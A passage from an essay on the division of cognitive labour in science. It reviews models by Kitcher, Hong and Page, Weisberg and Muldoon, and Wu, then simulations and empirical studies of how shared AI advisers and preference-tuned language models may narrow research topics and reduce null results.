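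The calculation also assumes that the researchers err independently. If all ten follow the same recommendation, and it favours the unpopular theory 5 per cent of the time, the chance that anyone tries that theory is 5 per cent instead of 40. In this example, losing all independence lowers the chance about as much as cutting each researcher's probability of trying the theory to a tenth.

A community doesn't benefit from having mistaken members when they share the same error. Suppose all ten chemists initially expect the garnet to work 60 per cent of the time and the neglected material 40 per cent, when the true figures are 50 and 60. They all test the garnet. Their estimate for it falls towards 50 per cent but almost certainly stays above 40, so they never test the neglected material. Ten more chemists with the same beliefs would only measure the garnet more precisely.

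If all ten chemists had overrated the neglected material instead, they would have tested it and learned its true success rate. Testing tends to correct shared optimism about a theory, but not shared pessimism about an untested one, because nobody tests it. The typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues described would produce such pessimism if it extends from familiar wording to familiar ideas, because every user would hear too little about the same unfamiliar theories. Making the chemists more stubborn wouldn't help, since they would all keep working on the garnet.

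## When variety of methods beats individual ability

Zollman's simulated scientists chose between two theories, but a chemist designing an electrolyte has to choose a material, an additive, a firing temperature and more, and these choices affect one another. Researchers have therefore also modeled how a scientific community should spread its work across many methods or possible solutions. In these models, variety can help even if nobody believes anything false.

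### Why the second-best method deserves some workers

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess and build models. Everybody agrees that a single chemist has a better chance with X-ray crystallography, so they all use it, and they still haven't found the structure.

These chemists ignore diminishing returns. In one of Kitcher's versions, a method's chance of success with n workers is

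p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is its chance with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly it responds to extra ones. Suppose there are ten chemists, k is 0.3, and p is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building. Kitcher also assumes, to keep the algebra simple, that the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances add up.

| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance of finding the structure |
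|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 47.5% |
| 7 | 3 | 61.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 62.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 62.1% |

The tenth chemist to use X-rays adds 0.9 percentage points to the community's chance of success, while the first to build models adds 7.8. But if model-building had a p below about 0.034, its first chemist would add less than the tenth X-ray chemist, so nobody should build models.

Kitcher also asked how scientists might reach a good split without anyone directing them. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. If all ten chemists use X-rays, each has a 4.8 per cent chance of the prize, while a chemist who switched to building models would have a 7.8 per cent chance. Chemists keep switching until seven use X-rays and three build models. The community's chance of success is then only one percentage point below its maximum.

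Competition works less well when a method needs a critical mass of workers. A single chemist who leaves the popular method then gains almost nothing, and Kitcher found that a large community could get stuck with everyone using it. He suggested that laboratory heads could help by moving whole groups to another method at once. Similarly, a language model that occasionally suggests a neglected electrolyte might draw only one laboratory to it at a time, which would be too few if the material needs a critical mass of researchers.

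### A random team against the best individuals

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, asked when an organisation that has tested 1,000 applicants would do better to hire twenty at random than the twenty highest scorers.

In their theorem, X is a finite set of possible solutions, V(x) is the value of solution x, and x\* is the only solution with the highest value. A problem solver is a function φ. If it starts from x, its search stops at φ(x). The theorem makes four assumptions:

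1. No solver ever makes a solution worse, and searching again from its stopping point changes nothing.
2. No solver reaches x\* from every starting point.
3. For every solution other than x\*, at least one solver moves away from it.
4. One solver has a higher average result than any other.

A group stops only at a solution that none of its members can improve. Hong and Page draw solvers at random and can draw the same type more than once. Their theorem is that, with probability 1, there are numbers N₁ < N such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn solvers does better than a group of the N₁ individually best solvers out of N drawn.

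*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four solutions and three solvers. Each entry under a solver is the solution where that solver stops.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

If all four starting points are equally likely, Solver 1 averages 0.75 and the other two average 0.69 each. Starting from a, Solver 1 gets to b and stops, and fifty copies of Solver 1 would stop there too. But Solver 2 can get from b to c, and Solver 1 can then get from c to d, so the two together always find the best solution. Solver 3 is as good as Solver 2 on its own, but it adds nothing when paired with Solver 1.

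In the proof, a large enough random group almost certainly includes every type of solver, so some member can always improve the solution until the group reaches x\*. If N is much larger than the group, the best N₁ solvers are all copies of the best type, and that type sometimes fails to reach x\*.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which 2,000 points around a circle each had a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three different numbers from 1 to 12, such as (1, 4, 11). It checked the points that many steps ahead and moved whenever it found a higher value. Group members took turns until nobody could improve the result. Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers averaged 92.56, while groups of ten random solvers averaged 94.53. When the numbers could go up to 20, the best solvers averaged 93.52 and the random ones 96.08. The best solvers tended to use the same numbers,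 so they got stuck at the same points.

The random solvers weren't much worse as individuals, though. In one typical run, the best of all the solvers scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. The simulation shows that a team can do better by giving up a little individual ability for variety, but it doesn't show that a team of poor researchers would beat a team of good ones.

### Thompson's objections and the replies

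In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It can fail when two solutions have the same value, because a solver may move from one to the other without improving anything. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes this.

Thompson calls the corrected theorem trivial because its assumptions almost contain its conclusion. A group that always succeeds will do better than one solver that sometimes fails. She imagines choosing among six types of solver by throwing a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six types, while the best fifty from 10,000 throws will almost certainly all be the best type. Employers, however, don't choose among identical copies of their applicants. Thompson points out that ten copies of an algorithm would all paint the same wall of a house,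 but ten people probably wouldn't.

This objection is weaker when fifty laboratories consult the same language model, because they really are using copies of one solver, although the copies don't always give the same answer.

Thompson also argued that the theorem doesn't explain the simulation. Unless the highest point is within a few steps ahead of the second-highest, every solver gets stuck at the second-highest, which breaks the third assumption. She attributed the random groups' success to randomness, which often improves algorithms. When she assembled groups with the greatest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, those groups did worse than the median random group.

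Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) defended the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. They repeated it on 1,000 landscapes, and nine random solvers beat the nine best on 97.6 per cent. They traced Thompson's result on maximally diverse groups to the measure of diversity, which compares two solvers' numbers position by position. That measure treats (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although both solvers look 5, 6 and 9 steps ahead. Groups that covered as many different numbers as possible did better than random groups.

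Grim and colleagues also summarise earlier replies. Page answered in 2015 that the problem with equal values is easy to fix. Daniel Kuehn argued in 2017 that Thompson's other points do little to undermine political theorists' use of the result. Singer showed in 2019 that, on some measures of diversity, diverse groups clearly beat random ones.

Romaniega wrote partly to answer Thompson's critics. He removes the identical copies, changes other assumptions, and proves a similar theorem in which ability beats diversity. He also argues that the original theorem needs solvers who can improve a solution where others fail, which is a kind of ability. Solver 2 has this ability because it can improve b, which helps the group, but its average score doesn't reflect that. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports another replication and concludes that Hong and Page's models can't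 reliably show when diversity beats ability.

The surviving claim is that the best team need not consist of the best individuals, because similar people get stuck in the same places. Whether the best individuals make the best team depends on the problem. On Hong and Page's random landscapes, a solver that does well on one landscape has no advantage on the next, so Grim and colleagues call the best performers lucky rather than expert. When they made the landscapes smoother, so that nearby points had similar values, skill carried over between landscapes. Beyond a moderate degree of smoothness, the nine best solvers slightly outperformed nine random ones.

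Letting solvers use a wider range of numbers favoured the random groups again, because it gave them more moves to try. So did letting all members search at the same time and continue from the best result, instead of taking turns. In many respects, groups that mixed top performers with random solvers did better than groups of either kind alone.

### Mavericks and followers

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists exploring a landscape where each point is a research approach and its height is the approach's scientific value. Followers favour approaches that others have found successful, while mavericks avoid approaches that others have tried. Communities of mavericks did far better than communities of followers. Mavericks also led followers to discover more, so Weisberg and Muldoon considered a mixture ideal in many fields.

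In 2015, Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson traced Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions to errors in their study. They argued that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown a benefit from dividing the work. Johanna Thoma objected the same year that a community entirely of mavericks would do best in Weisberg and Muldoon's model, which she blamed on implausible assumptions about how scientists move between approaches and what they know. In her own model, explorers and scientists who build on existing work did benefit from each other, but only if they were flexible enough to change approach and aware of work unlike their own.

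### Landscapes with many peaks

An NK landscape, which comes from theoretical biology, can have many more peaks than Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape. An approach consists of N choices, each with two options, 0 and 1. Each choice contributes an amount that depends on the option chosen for it and on the options chosen for K other choices. The approach's score is the average of these contributions. Wu (2023) explains in *Better than Best* that the landscape has a single peak if K is 0. If K is N − 1, changing one choice affects every contribution, and the scores of neighbouring approaches are unrelated.

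Suppose an electrolyte recipe has three choices (N = 3), in this order: material, additive and firing temperature. For each choice, option 0 is the usual one for a garnet and option 1 suits a neglected material. Each choice's contribution also depends on one other choice (K = 1). The material's contribution depends on the additive, the additive's on the temperature, and the temperature's on the material. Suppose also that the same table gives the contribution of each choice.

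| This choice | Other choice is 0 | Other choice is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The garnet recipe, 000, scores 0.60. Changing only the material gives 100, which has contributions of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3 and scores 0.37. All recipes with a single 1 score 0.37, those with two 1s score 0.47, and 111 scores 0.90.

The garnet recipe, 000, is a local peak because changing any one thing lowers the score. A chemist who starts there, changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will never leave. A chemist at 110 has a worse recipe but needs to change only the temperature to reach the best one. To find the best recipe, the community may therefore need someone to work for a while on a recipe worse than the garnet one.

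### Copying the best, or something better

In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated networks of agents searching NK landscapes. The agents periodically copied their neighbours' best solution and otherwise tried changing one choice at a time. Well-connected networks improved faster at first but ended with worse solutions, because the agents all copied an early success before exploring the alternatives.

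Wu changed only the copying rule. Instead of the best solution they could see, agents in one community copied any better-performing neighbour at random.

The electrolyte example illustrates the difference. Suppose three chemists have the recipes 000, 110 and 100. They compare results every fifth round, starting now, and search alone in between. If they copy the best, they all adopt 000 and stay there. If they copy anything better, the chemist with 110 still adopts 000, but the one with 100 is equally likely to pick 000 or 110. If she picks 110, she has four rounds in which to change one choice at random, with a one-in-three chance each time of changing the temperature. Her overall chance of reaching 111 is

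½ × (1 − (2/3)⁴) ≈ 0.40

and the others would then copy her. If the chemists compared results every round, she would switch to 000 before she could try a different temperature.

Wu simulated communities of 100 agents facing 20 choices, which allow over a million solutions. The "better" rule led to higher final scores in over 74 per cent of the parameter combinations, including every combination where agents didn't copy each other every round. It still worked well in densely connected networks, so a community could explore without restricting communication.

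However, communities that copied the best led at first. In mixed communities, agents who copied the best also scored higher early on, and later benefited from what the others found. A language model that recommends its top-rated material to every laboratory encourages them all to follow the "best" rule. Suggesting any of several improvements on what a laboratory already does would be closer to the "better" rule.

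### Scientists with different standards

All these models assume that scientists agree on which of two solutions is better. *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?* (Michelini and Osorio, 2025) drops this assumption. It defines evaluative diversity as scientists judging the same approaches by different but legitimate standards, such as conductivity and cost.

Their main simulations used NK landscapes with 30 scientists, N = 10 and K = 5. A diversity coefficient, d, set the probability that scientists disagreed about the value of a given contribution. Each scientist changed one choice at a time and could adopt other scientists' approaches. The community's success was the average score that its members gave their own final approaches.

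Scientists with different standards explored more approaches, but they benefited only if everyone shared findings with everyone else, including findings about approaches they had rejected. Suppose the chemist who wants conductivity tries a cheap material and drops it. The colleague who cares about cost would want to know about it, but won't hear of it if chemists report only what they adopt. Michelini and Osorio call such second-hand finds "proxy serendipity". With full sharing and d at about 0.3 or higher, diverse communities eventually outperformed uniform ones, even when the uniform ones had the sparse network that suited them best. The diverse communities were well behind for the first 30 to 40 rounds, however.

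The benefit of diversity disappeared when Michelini and Osorio picked one scientist's standards at random and treated them as the only correct ones. Diverse communities then never did better than uniform ones, and more diversity made them perform worse.

A single reward model that scores every idea resembles a community with d = 0. This is fine if one standard is correct and the reward model has learned it. But a reward model trained on the combined judgments of laboratories with different aims may give a low score to a material that would suit one of them perfectly. A language model tuned on those scores would rarely mention the material, so that laboratory would lose the second-hand find as well. This is only an analogy, because Michelini and Osorio did not simulate reward models.

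### When variety helps and when it doesn't

Variety helps most when a problem has many local peaks. If there is only one peak, everyone who keeps improving their solution will reach it, so exploring elsewhere wastes effort. In Michelini and Osorio's simulations, raising K hurt uniform communities more than well-connected diverse ones. It's unclear how rugged the search for electrolytes is, but a neglected material that needs its own additive and temperature would create the kind of trap described in the example.

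A community also needs time to explore. Wu's "better" communities and Michelini and Osorio's diverse ones both started slowly, so a field that needs an adequate answer soon may do better by copying its best current solution. Group size also matters. Grim and colleagues found that small groups gained more from the best performers, while large groups gained more from random members.

Finally, the members have to be competent. Hong and Page's solvers never make a solution worse, and everyone in the group recognises an improvement immediately and without effort. Chemists have no such quick and reliable test. Adding people or models that propose unusual materials won't help if their proposals are bad, or if, like Solver 3, they can't improve any solution that their colleagues are stuck on.

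## Simulations of scientists who consult a shared AI system

Wu's simulated communities usually ended up with worse solutions when agents copied the best recipe they could see. An AI system that gives everyone the same recipe might have a similar effect. Fazelpour and colleagues added an AI adviser to an NK landscape to find out when it would.

In the running example, research teams are developing drugs for a neglected disease. Each team, or agent, makes 20 yes-or-no choices. The AI can advise on ten "computational" choices, such as how to screen molecules, but not on the other ten, such as how to involve patients in a trial. The main results are for communities of 100 agents, each with the expertise to change ten of the 20 choices on its own. The value of each choice depends on nine others.

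In every round, an agent does one of three things:

- In 10 per cent of rounds, it looks at its neighbours in a random network and copies the most successful one, if that one is doing better.
- In some of the remaining rounds, it asks the AI. The "use rate" sets how often.
- Otherwise it explores, by changing one choice within its own expertise and keeping the change if its score improves.

A failed attempt still uses up a round. At a use rate of 0.5, an agent spends about 45 of every 100 rounds asking the AI and 45 exploring. At 0.875, the highest rate in the study, it spends about 79 rounds asking and only 11 exploring.

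The simplest AI finds the highest-scoring agent in the whole community and recommends that agent's ten computational choices to everyone who asks. An agent adopts all ten if combining them with its other choices improves its score. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with those of otherwise identical communities without AI.

### How cleanly the problem splits

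Advice about part of a recipe may be useless to someone whose other steps are different. For example, an AI might recommend the additive and firing temperature used by the most successful battery laboratory. If these work only because that laboratory presses its powder unusually hard, most other laboratories will gain nothing from them.

Modularity measures how far the two groups of choices are separate problems. For either group,

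modularity = Σ k_in / (Σ k_in + Σ k_out)

where the sums run over the choices in the group. For each choice, k_in counts the choices in the same group that affect its value, including itself, and k_out counts those in the other group. In the main runs, ten choices affect each value, so a modularity of 0.8 means that on average eight of them belong to the same group. At 1, the two groups don't affect each other at all. Fazelpour and colleagues tried values from 0.6 to 1.

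At 0.8 or more, communities with the AI ended with higher average scores than communities without it, most reliably when agents used it at low to moderate rates. At 0.7 or less, the AI made little difference at best, and heavy use lowered the final scores.

Uniform advice also reduced diversity in every setting, by 25 per cent on average. To measure diversity, the researchers counted how many of the 20 choices each pair of agents made differently, averaged the counts across pairs, and added up the averages over time. Nearly all communities, with or without AI, agreed on a single strategy within 100 rounds, so this measures transient diversity.

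Diversity fell most at high modularity, where the AI also improved the final scores. At low modularity, diversity fell less, but performance stagnated or declined. Diversity can therefore fall because agents have learned of better methods and stopped using inferior ones. Evidence that AI has made a field's methods more alike doesn't by itself show that the field is worse off.

### Why the advice can do harm

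When an AI gives every agent the same advice, the community can agree too early. Agents copy the computational choices of the current top scorer and their own scores jump, but the top scorer may have found only a local optimum. Even when the problem splits completely into independent parts, the AI's benefit shrinks as agents use it more.

When the problem doesn't split cleanly, the advice often doesn't fit, and the agent wastes a round it could have used to explore. Fewer agents then find anything new, so their neighbours have less to copy. The leader wastes rounds too, because the AI can only suggest what the leader is already doing.

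More capable communities can lose more by consulting a shared AI. Fazelpour and colleagues compared agents who could change only five choices on their own with agents who could change 15. The AI raised early scores in both communities, so early results alone would have made it look helpful in both. By the end, the less capable community still had a small gain, while the more capable one was often worse off than it would have been without AI. Its agents could together have covered most of the choices, so they lost more by exploring less.

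### Randomised and personalised advice

Fazelpour and colleagues tested two proposed remedies. The randomised AI picks one of the ten highest-scoring agents at random and recommends that agent's computational choices. The personalised AI finds the single change to the asking agent's computational choices that would raise that agent's score the most.

| Advice | Problem splits cleanly | Problem doesn't split cleanly | Transient diversity |
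|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Helps at low to moderate use | Little benefit, harmful at high use | Falls everywhere |
| Randomised | Helps, even at high use | Ineffective or harmful | Falls everywhere |
| Personalised | Helps, but less than at lower modularity | Helps substantially | Steady or slightly higher at low use |

Randomising the advice keeps agents from all adopting the same strategy too soon, but it doesn't match the advice to each agent's circumstances. For example, a laboratory with unusual equipment would get a different unsuitable recipe each time. Personalised advice is tailored to each agent, and it can also preserve variety because agents with different strategies receive different suggestions.

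When the two groups of choices were completely separate, randomised advice did slightly better than personalised advice. Fazelpour and colleagues suggest that this is because always taking the best single step leads agents to the nearest local peak, and because agents no longer learn anything about the other choices from time spent asking about computational ones. In support of this, communities did better when the AI could recommend two changes at once, and also when agents did most of their own exploring where the AI couldn't help.

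Like the uniform AI, another version recommended all ten of another agent's computational choices, but it picked the agent whose choices would work best for the agent asking. It did much better than the uniform AI, which suggests that how well the advice fits the agent matters more than the size of the suggested change.

However, the personalised AI knows the true score of every strategy it considers, so asking it once is like running one experiment and getting the results of ten. Its advantage over having no AI therefore comes partly from these extra results, which no adviser can offer a chemist who needs months to test a material. Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge that this AI is highly idealised, though one that sometimes suggested a random change did only slightly worse. A real adviser would also have to know things about a laboratory that nobody has written down.

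Bad advice also wastes unrealistically little time in these simulations. Agents see at once whether a change helps, so they lose only one round to a useless suggestion, whereas a laboratory could spend a year on it.

### Errors that more studies can't remove

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, a later version of their survey of preprint authors, simulated how accurately a field measures effects that it has already decided to study. Each study reports

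true effect + shared bias + error

The shared bias, B, is the same in every study of a question. The errors of any two studies of the question have correlation ρ, so they are partly shared as well. If one study's error has variance σ², the mean squared error of the average of n studies is

MSE = B² + σ²ρ + σ²(1 − ρ)/n

Only the last term contains n, so more studies can reduce only that term. The table shows the total for σ = 1 and B = 0.1.

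| Studies | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

When studies have a pairwise correlation of ρ, n of them provide only as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent studies, which can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.2, the limit is five independent studies, so the thousandth study adds almost nothing.

Bao and colleagues assume that full automation raises the number of studies per question from 3 to 30 and the correlation between them from 0.01 to 0.2. By their formula, the equivalent number of independent studies rises only from 2.9 to 4.4. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) similarly warns that agreement among AI agents may be weak evidence if the agents share models and training data.

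The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and the right number could change as models improve. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites earlier work on multiple-choice benchmarks in which more capable models made more similar errors. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), agents that carried out whole studies used varied methods but reached consistent results. We can't tell from consistency alone whether the agents were all correct or all made the same mistake.

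### What missing null results add

The simulation also includes a file drawer, meaning that most studies reporting an effect below zero go unpublished. If the true effect is zero, overestimates and underestimates would tend to cancel if every study were published. With most of the negative results missing, the published average is too high, however many studies there are. When 98 per cent of them are unpublished, the average is too high by 0.77σ. For a true effect of 2σ, it is too high by only 0.05σ, because few studies would report a value below zero anyway. Bao and colleagues assume that most effects are small, so the distortion is large for most questions.

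The score for a field, called net knowledge, is 1 minus the average MSE over 20,000 simulated questions. With full automation and no suppression, the MSE is 0.01 + 0.2 + 0.027, so net knowledge is 0.76. With 98 per cent suppression, net knowledge falls to 0.47.

Bao and colleagues assume that human researchers already suppress 90 per cent of these results, and they report that full automation would score 0.53 if suppression stayed at that rate. The extra suppression by AI therefore accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.29 lost.

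Whether full automation does harm in this model depends on how many studies a field already has. The next table shows the formula's results for the published parameters, assuming that the file drawer is the only shared bias without AI and that a mature field differs only in having more studies per question at every level of AI use.

| Studies per question, without AI and with full AI | Net knowledge without AI | With full AI |
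|---|---|---|
| Young field: 1.8 and 18 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Baseline: 3 and 30 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Mature field: 5.4 and 54 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

The young field gains because it had too few studies to average out independent error. The mature field had already averaged out much of it, so extra studies add little, but the field still takes on all the new shared error. Bao and colleagues conclude that a mixture of human and AI research is best, with less AI in mature fields. If every parameter changes linearly with AI use, the baseline field peaks at about 0.65, when AI use is roughly a quarter of full use.

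These figures depend heavily on the suppression rates. Bao and colleagues based them on how seldom humans and models propose null hypotheses, but a scientist who rarely proposes a null hypothesis may still publish a null result. The simulation also treats any value below zero as null, whereas in practice a null result is one too close to zero, on either side, to count as an effect.

### What neither simulation contains

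Neither model includes an AI that proposes new hypotheses from a distribution narrowed by preference tuning. Fazelpour and colleagues' uniform and randomised AIs can recommend only computational choices that some agent already uses. Their single-step personalised AI can recommend untried choices, but it selects them by their true value rather than by how well people like them. In Bao and colleagues' model, nobody chooses what to study. The simulation gives every question its share of studies, so a field can't study one material repeatedly and neglect another.

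*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reviews other models of populations that learn from AI. In one of them, people choose between making an effort themselves and using an AI that becomes less beneficial with use, and they can end up worse off than before AI. Peterson's 2024 model is the closest to the missing one. As *How AI Might Be Recycling—and Shrinking—Knowledge* describes it, people either pay for a sample from the true distribution of knowledge or take one from an AI that cuts off the extremes of that distribution. This AI is narrow, but people only learn from its samples and don't test them as hypotheses. It also differs from a preference-tuned model, because preference tuning usually makes rare answers rarer instead of cutting them off.

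MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which knowledge declines because people who rely on AI put less effort into learning. This decline could happen even if the AI offered every hypothesis worth considering.

### How to build the missing model

A modeller could keep Fazelpour and colleagues' landscape and add an AI that draws its suggestions from a probability distribution over strategies, including untried ones. The same community would consult either a base model, that model after supervised fine-tuning, or the fine-tuned model after preference tuning. Comparing the last two would isolate the effect of preference tuning, and comparing each with a community without AI would show whether consulting it helped.

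A simulation could start from Karouzos and colleagues' measurements when setting how narrow to make the AI system's distribution of answers. Over all of post-training, the effective number of answers in a set of 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 on average, and from 6.9 to 2.6 for stories. But those numbers don't determine what happens to rare hypotheses. In the invented example below, fifty laboratories each ask the AI system once which of five materials to test.

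| | Garnet | NASICON | Third | Fourth | Neglected | Effective number | Chance that someone hears of the neglected one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 58% | 18% | 11% | 8% | 5% | 3.4 | 92% |
| After, all sharpened | 84.5% | 9.1% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.8 | 33% |
| After, neglected one spared | 86% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 5% | 1.8 | 92% |

The second row shows the original probabilities raised to the power 1.9 and rescaled, which is the effect a bias towards familiar answers would have. The distribution in the third row is equally narrow by the usual measure, but the community loses nothing that matters here. Applying the simulation to preference tuning would therefore require measuring how often a language model proposes unusual but worthwhile hypotheses just before and just after tuning, which nobody has done.

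The chance that somebody tests the neglected material also depends on how many laboratories follow the AI. If 25 of the fifty choose for themselves and still pick it 5 per cent of the time, the chance is 77 per cent, even though the other 25 follow the sharpened distribution. If only ten choose for themselves, the chance is 57 per cent.

The table assumes that the laboratories' answers are independent. If they all acted on the same answer, the chance would be 5 per cent before tuning and 0.8 per cent afterwards. Real laboratories probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Bisht and colleagues' comparison of models can't show where, because of the problem with embeddings that Schaeffer and colleagues raised. Finding out would require counting distinct hypotheses.

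The harm also depends on how many more hypotheses AI allows a field to test. With the sharpened distribution, the fifty laboratories would need about 6.4 times as many tests to get back to a 92 per cent chance of trying the neglected material. The tenfold increase in studies that Bao and colleagues assume would be more than enough. Such an increase might be realistic where the experiments run on a computer, but a chemist's slowest step is usually making and testing the material, and getting suggestions faster doesn't speed that up.

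## What the scientific record shows so far

If AI advice narrows science, some sign of it should by now appear in papers and grant proposals. Three research groups have searched very large collections of both.

### Four decades of AI in the natural sciences

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared papers that use AI with papers that don't. Their dataset contained 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A classifier they trained to recognise AI methods from titles and abstracts identified 310,957 of these papers, or 0.75 per cent, as using AI.

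Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. The researchers represented each paper as a point in an embedding space and measured the "diameter" of samples of papers. The median diameter was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers, and smaller in all six disciplines. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

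The abstract describes the first result as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics that scientists study by 4.63 per cent. However, the figure compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, rather than science before and after AI. Adding a cluster of similar papers narrows a literature only if their authors would otherwise have written about something else, and fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI over the whole period.

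Preference tuning can explain very little of this result. About 43 of the 45 years in the data came before 2023, when large numbers of scientists began using tuned chat models, although the last two years contain a disproportionate share of the AI papers. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and convolutional neural networks, which are mostly used on images. Neither involves preference tuning. Hao and colleagues describe their results for the years since 2023 as preliminary and consistent with the earlier periods.

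Their best explanation is the supply of data. Areas with plenty of data attracted a disproportionate share of AI research, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority were almost unrelated to AI use. A chemist who wants to train a model to predict conductivity needs measurements from many similar materials, which is a reason to study garnets regardless of what a chatbot recommends. This concentration on data-rich areas is close to the monoculture that Messeri and Crockett feared, and it can arise without language models.

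Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Ambitious scientists may simply adopt new methods sooner. The career advantages persisted when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but this comparison doesn't remove unrecorded differences.

The drop in mutual citation is harder to interpret. In Zollman's simulations, scientists who know less about one another's results can keep pursuing more approaches. Hao and colleagues instead suspect that the drop reflects duplicated work. Among pairs of papers that cite a common source, they found that the closest pairs that did not cite each other were 76.51 per cent closer in content than the closest pairs that did. Part of this gap may arise because there were about ten times as many pairs that did not cite each other, and the closest pairs in a larger group tend to be closer.

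The classifier also misses the AI use most relevant here, which is asking a model what to test. A chemist who asks a chatbot which electrolyte to try, makes that electrolyte and never mentions the chatbot would count as not using AI.

### Grant proposals since ChatGPT

Grant proposals are better evidence, because scientists write them before doing the research. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 5,700 confidential proposals, including unfunded ones, that two large American universities sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It also analyzes the public abstracts of 131,000 awards. Both sets run from 2021 to 2025.

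One study estimated how much of an abstract a language model had written or edited by comparing the vocabulary of abstracts from 2021 with that of GPT-3.5's rewrites of them. The estimated share of machine-modified sentences rose sharply from 2023. Abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no such sentences and one with roughly 10 to 15 per cent.

Qian and colleagues then measured each abstract's average embedding distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the abstracts within each year. They found that the same investigator's proposals were less distinctive when that investigator used a language model more. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of use was associated with a drop in rank of about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and 4 for NIH awards. This is a modest shift, which would move a typical NSF award from the middle of the ranking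 to about the 45th percentile.

At the NIH, the same increase in use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher. Among funded projects, it was also associated with about 5 per cent more papers in the first year or two, but not with significantly more highly cited ones. At the NSF, use was not significantly associated with either funding or the number of papers. If the NIH association is causal, applicants have a good reason to keep using language models even if the agency funds a less varied set of projects as a result.

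Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes the result as causal, which Qian and colleagues do not. They point out that investigators may rely on a model more when a project is already incremental or close to an agency's priorities. In that case, the choice of project would explain both the machine-written sentences and the lack of distinctiveness.

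Shared phrasing is another possible explanation, and the researchers tested it. They had a language model reword abstracts from 2021 while keeping the science the same, and the average distinctiveness hardly changed. This is good evidence that polishing alone doesn't produce the effect, but weaker evidence about drafting, because a model that writes an abstract from a few notes may add familiar aims and motivations that the investigator never chose.

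The comparison also ranks proposal abstracts only against others from the same year. When some fall in the ranking, others rise, so it can't show whether proposals as a whole became less varied after 2022.

Unlike most of Hao and colleagues' data, these proposals were written when scientists were using tuned models. But the models also learned from published papers and public records of funded projects, which could make proposals more similar to the previous year's awards even without preference tuning.

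### Fewer null claims

The third group, Bao and colleagues, added an analysis of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science to their survey of preprint authors. They ran their classifier for null hypotheses on every sentence of every abstract from 2010 to 2025. On average, 74 per cent of the medical abstracts and 77 per cent of the social science abstracts contained no null claim. That share had been falling, perhaps because more researchers were registering their hypotheses in advance and worrying about replication. It rose in both fields after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and more so in medicine, where AI is more popular.

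The study measured each field's breadth as the average distance of its papers from the field's centre in embedding space. After ChatGPT's release, breadth first increased and then, in medicine, decreased. The centre also moved further from its 2010 position, and it moved more in medicine.

Bao and colleagues write that language models caused these changes, but their evidence is the timing and the difference between two fields. Research on Covid-19 surged and then receded over the same period, which could have changed both the breadth of medical research and the share of null claims.

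The speed of the change is also a reason for doubt. Many medical studies take years, so scientists had chosen most of the hypotheses in the papers of early 2023 before ChatGPT existed. An early change is more likely to reflect how authors wrote their abstracts. The classifier relies on wording, including negations such as "no effect". If a language model rewrites "the drug had no effect" as "outcomes remained comparable", or drops the sentence to make room for a more exciting one, the classifier could find fewer null claims even though just as many studies found nothing. That would still harm readers, but it wouldn't mean scientists had stopped testing null hypotheses.

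Even if language models did cause the change, the reason could be the file drawer, which affects base models too, and not preference tuning.

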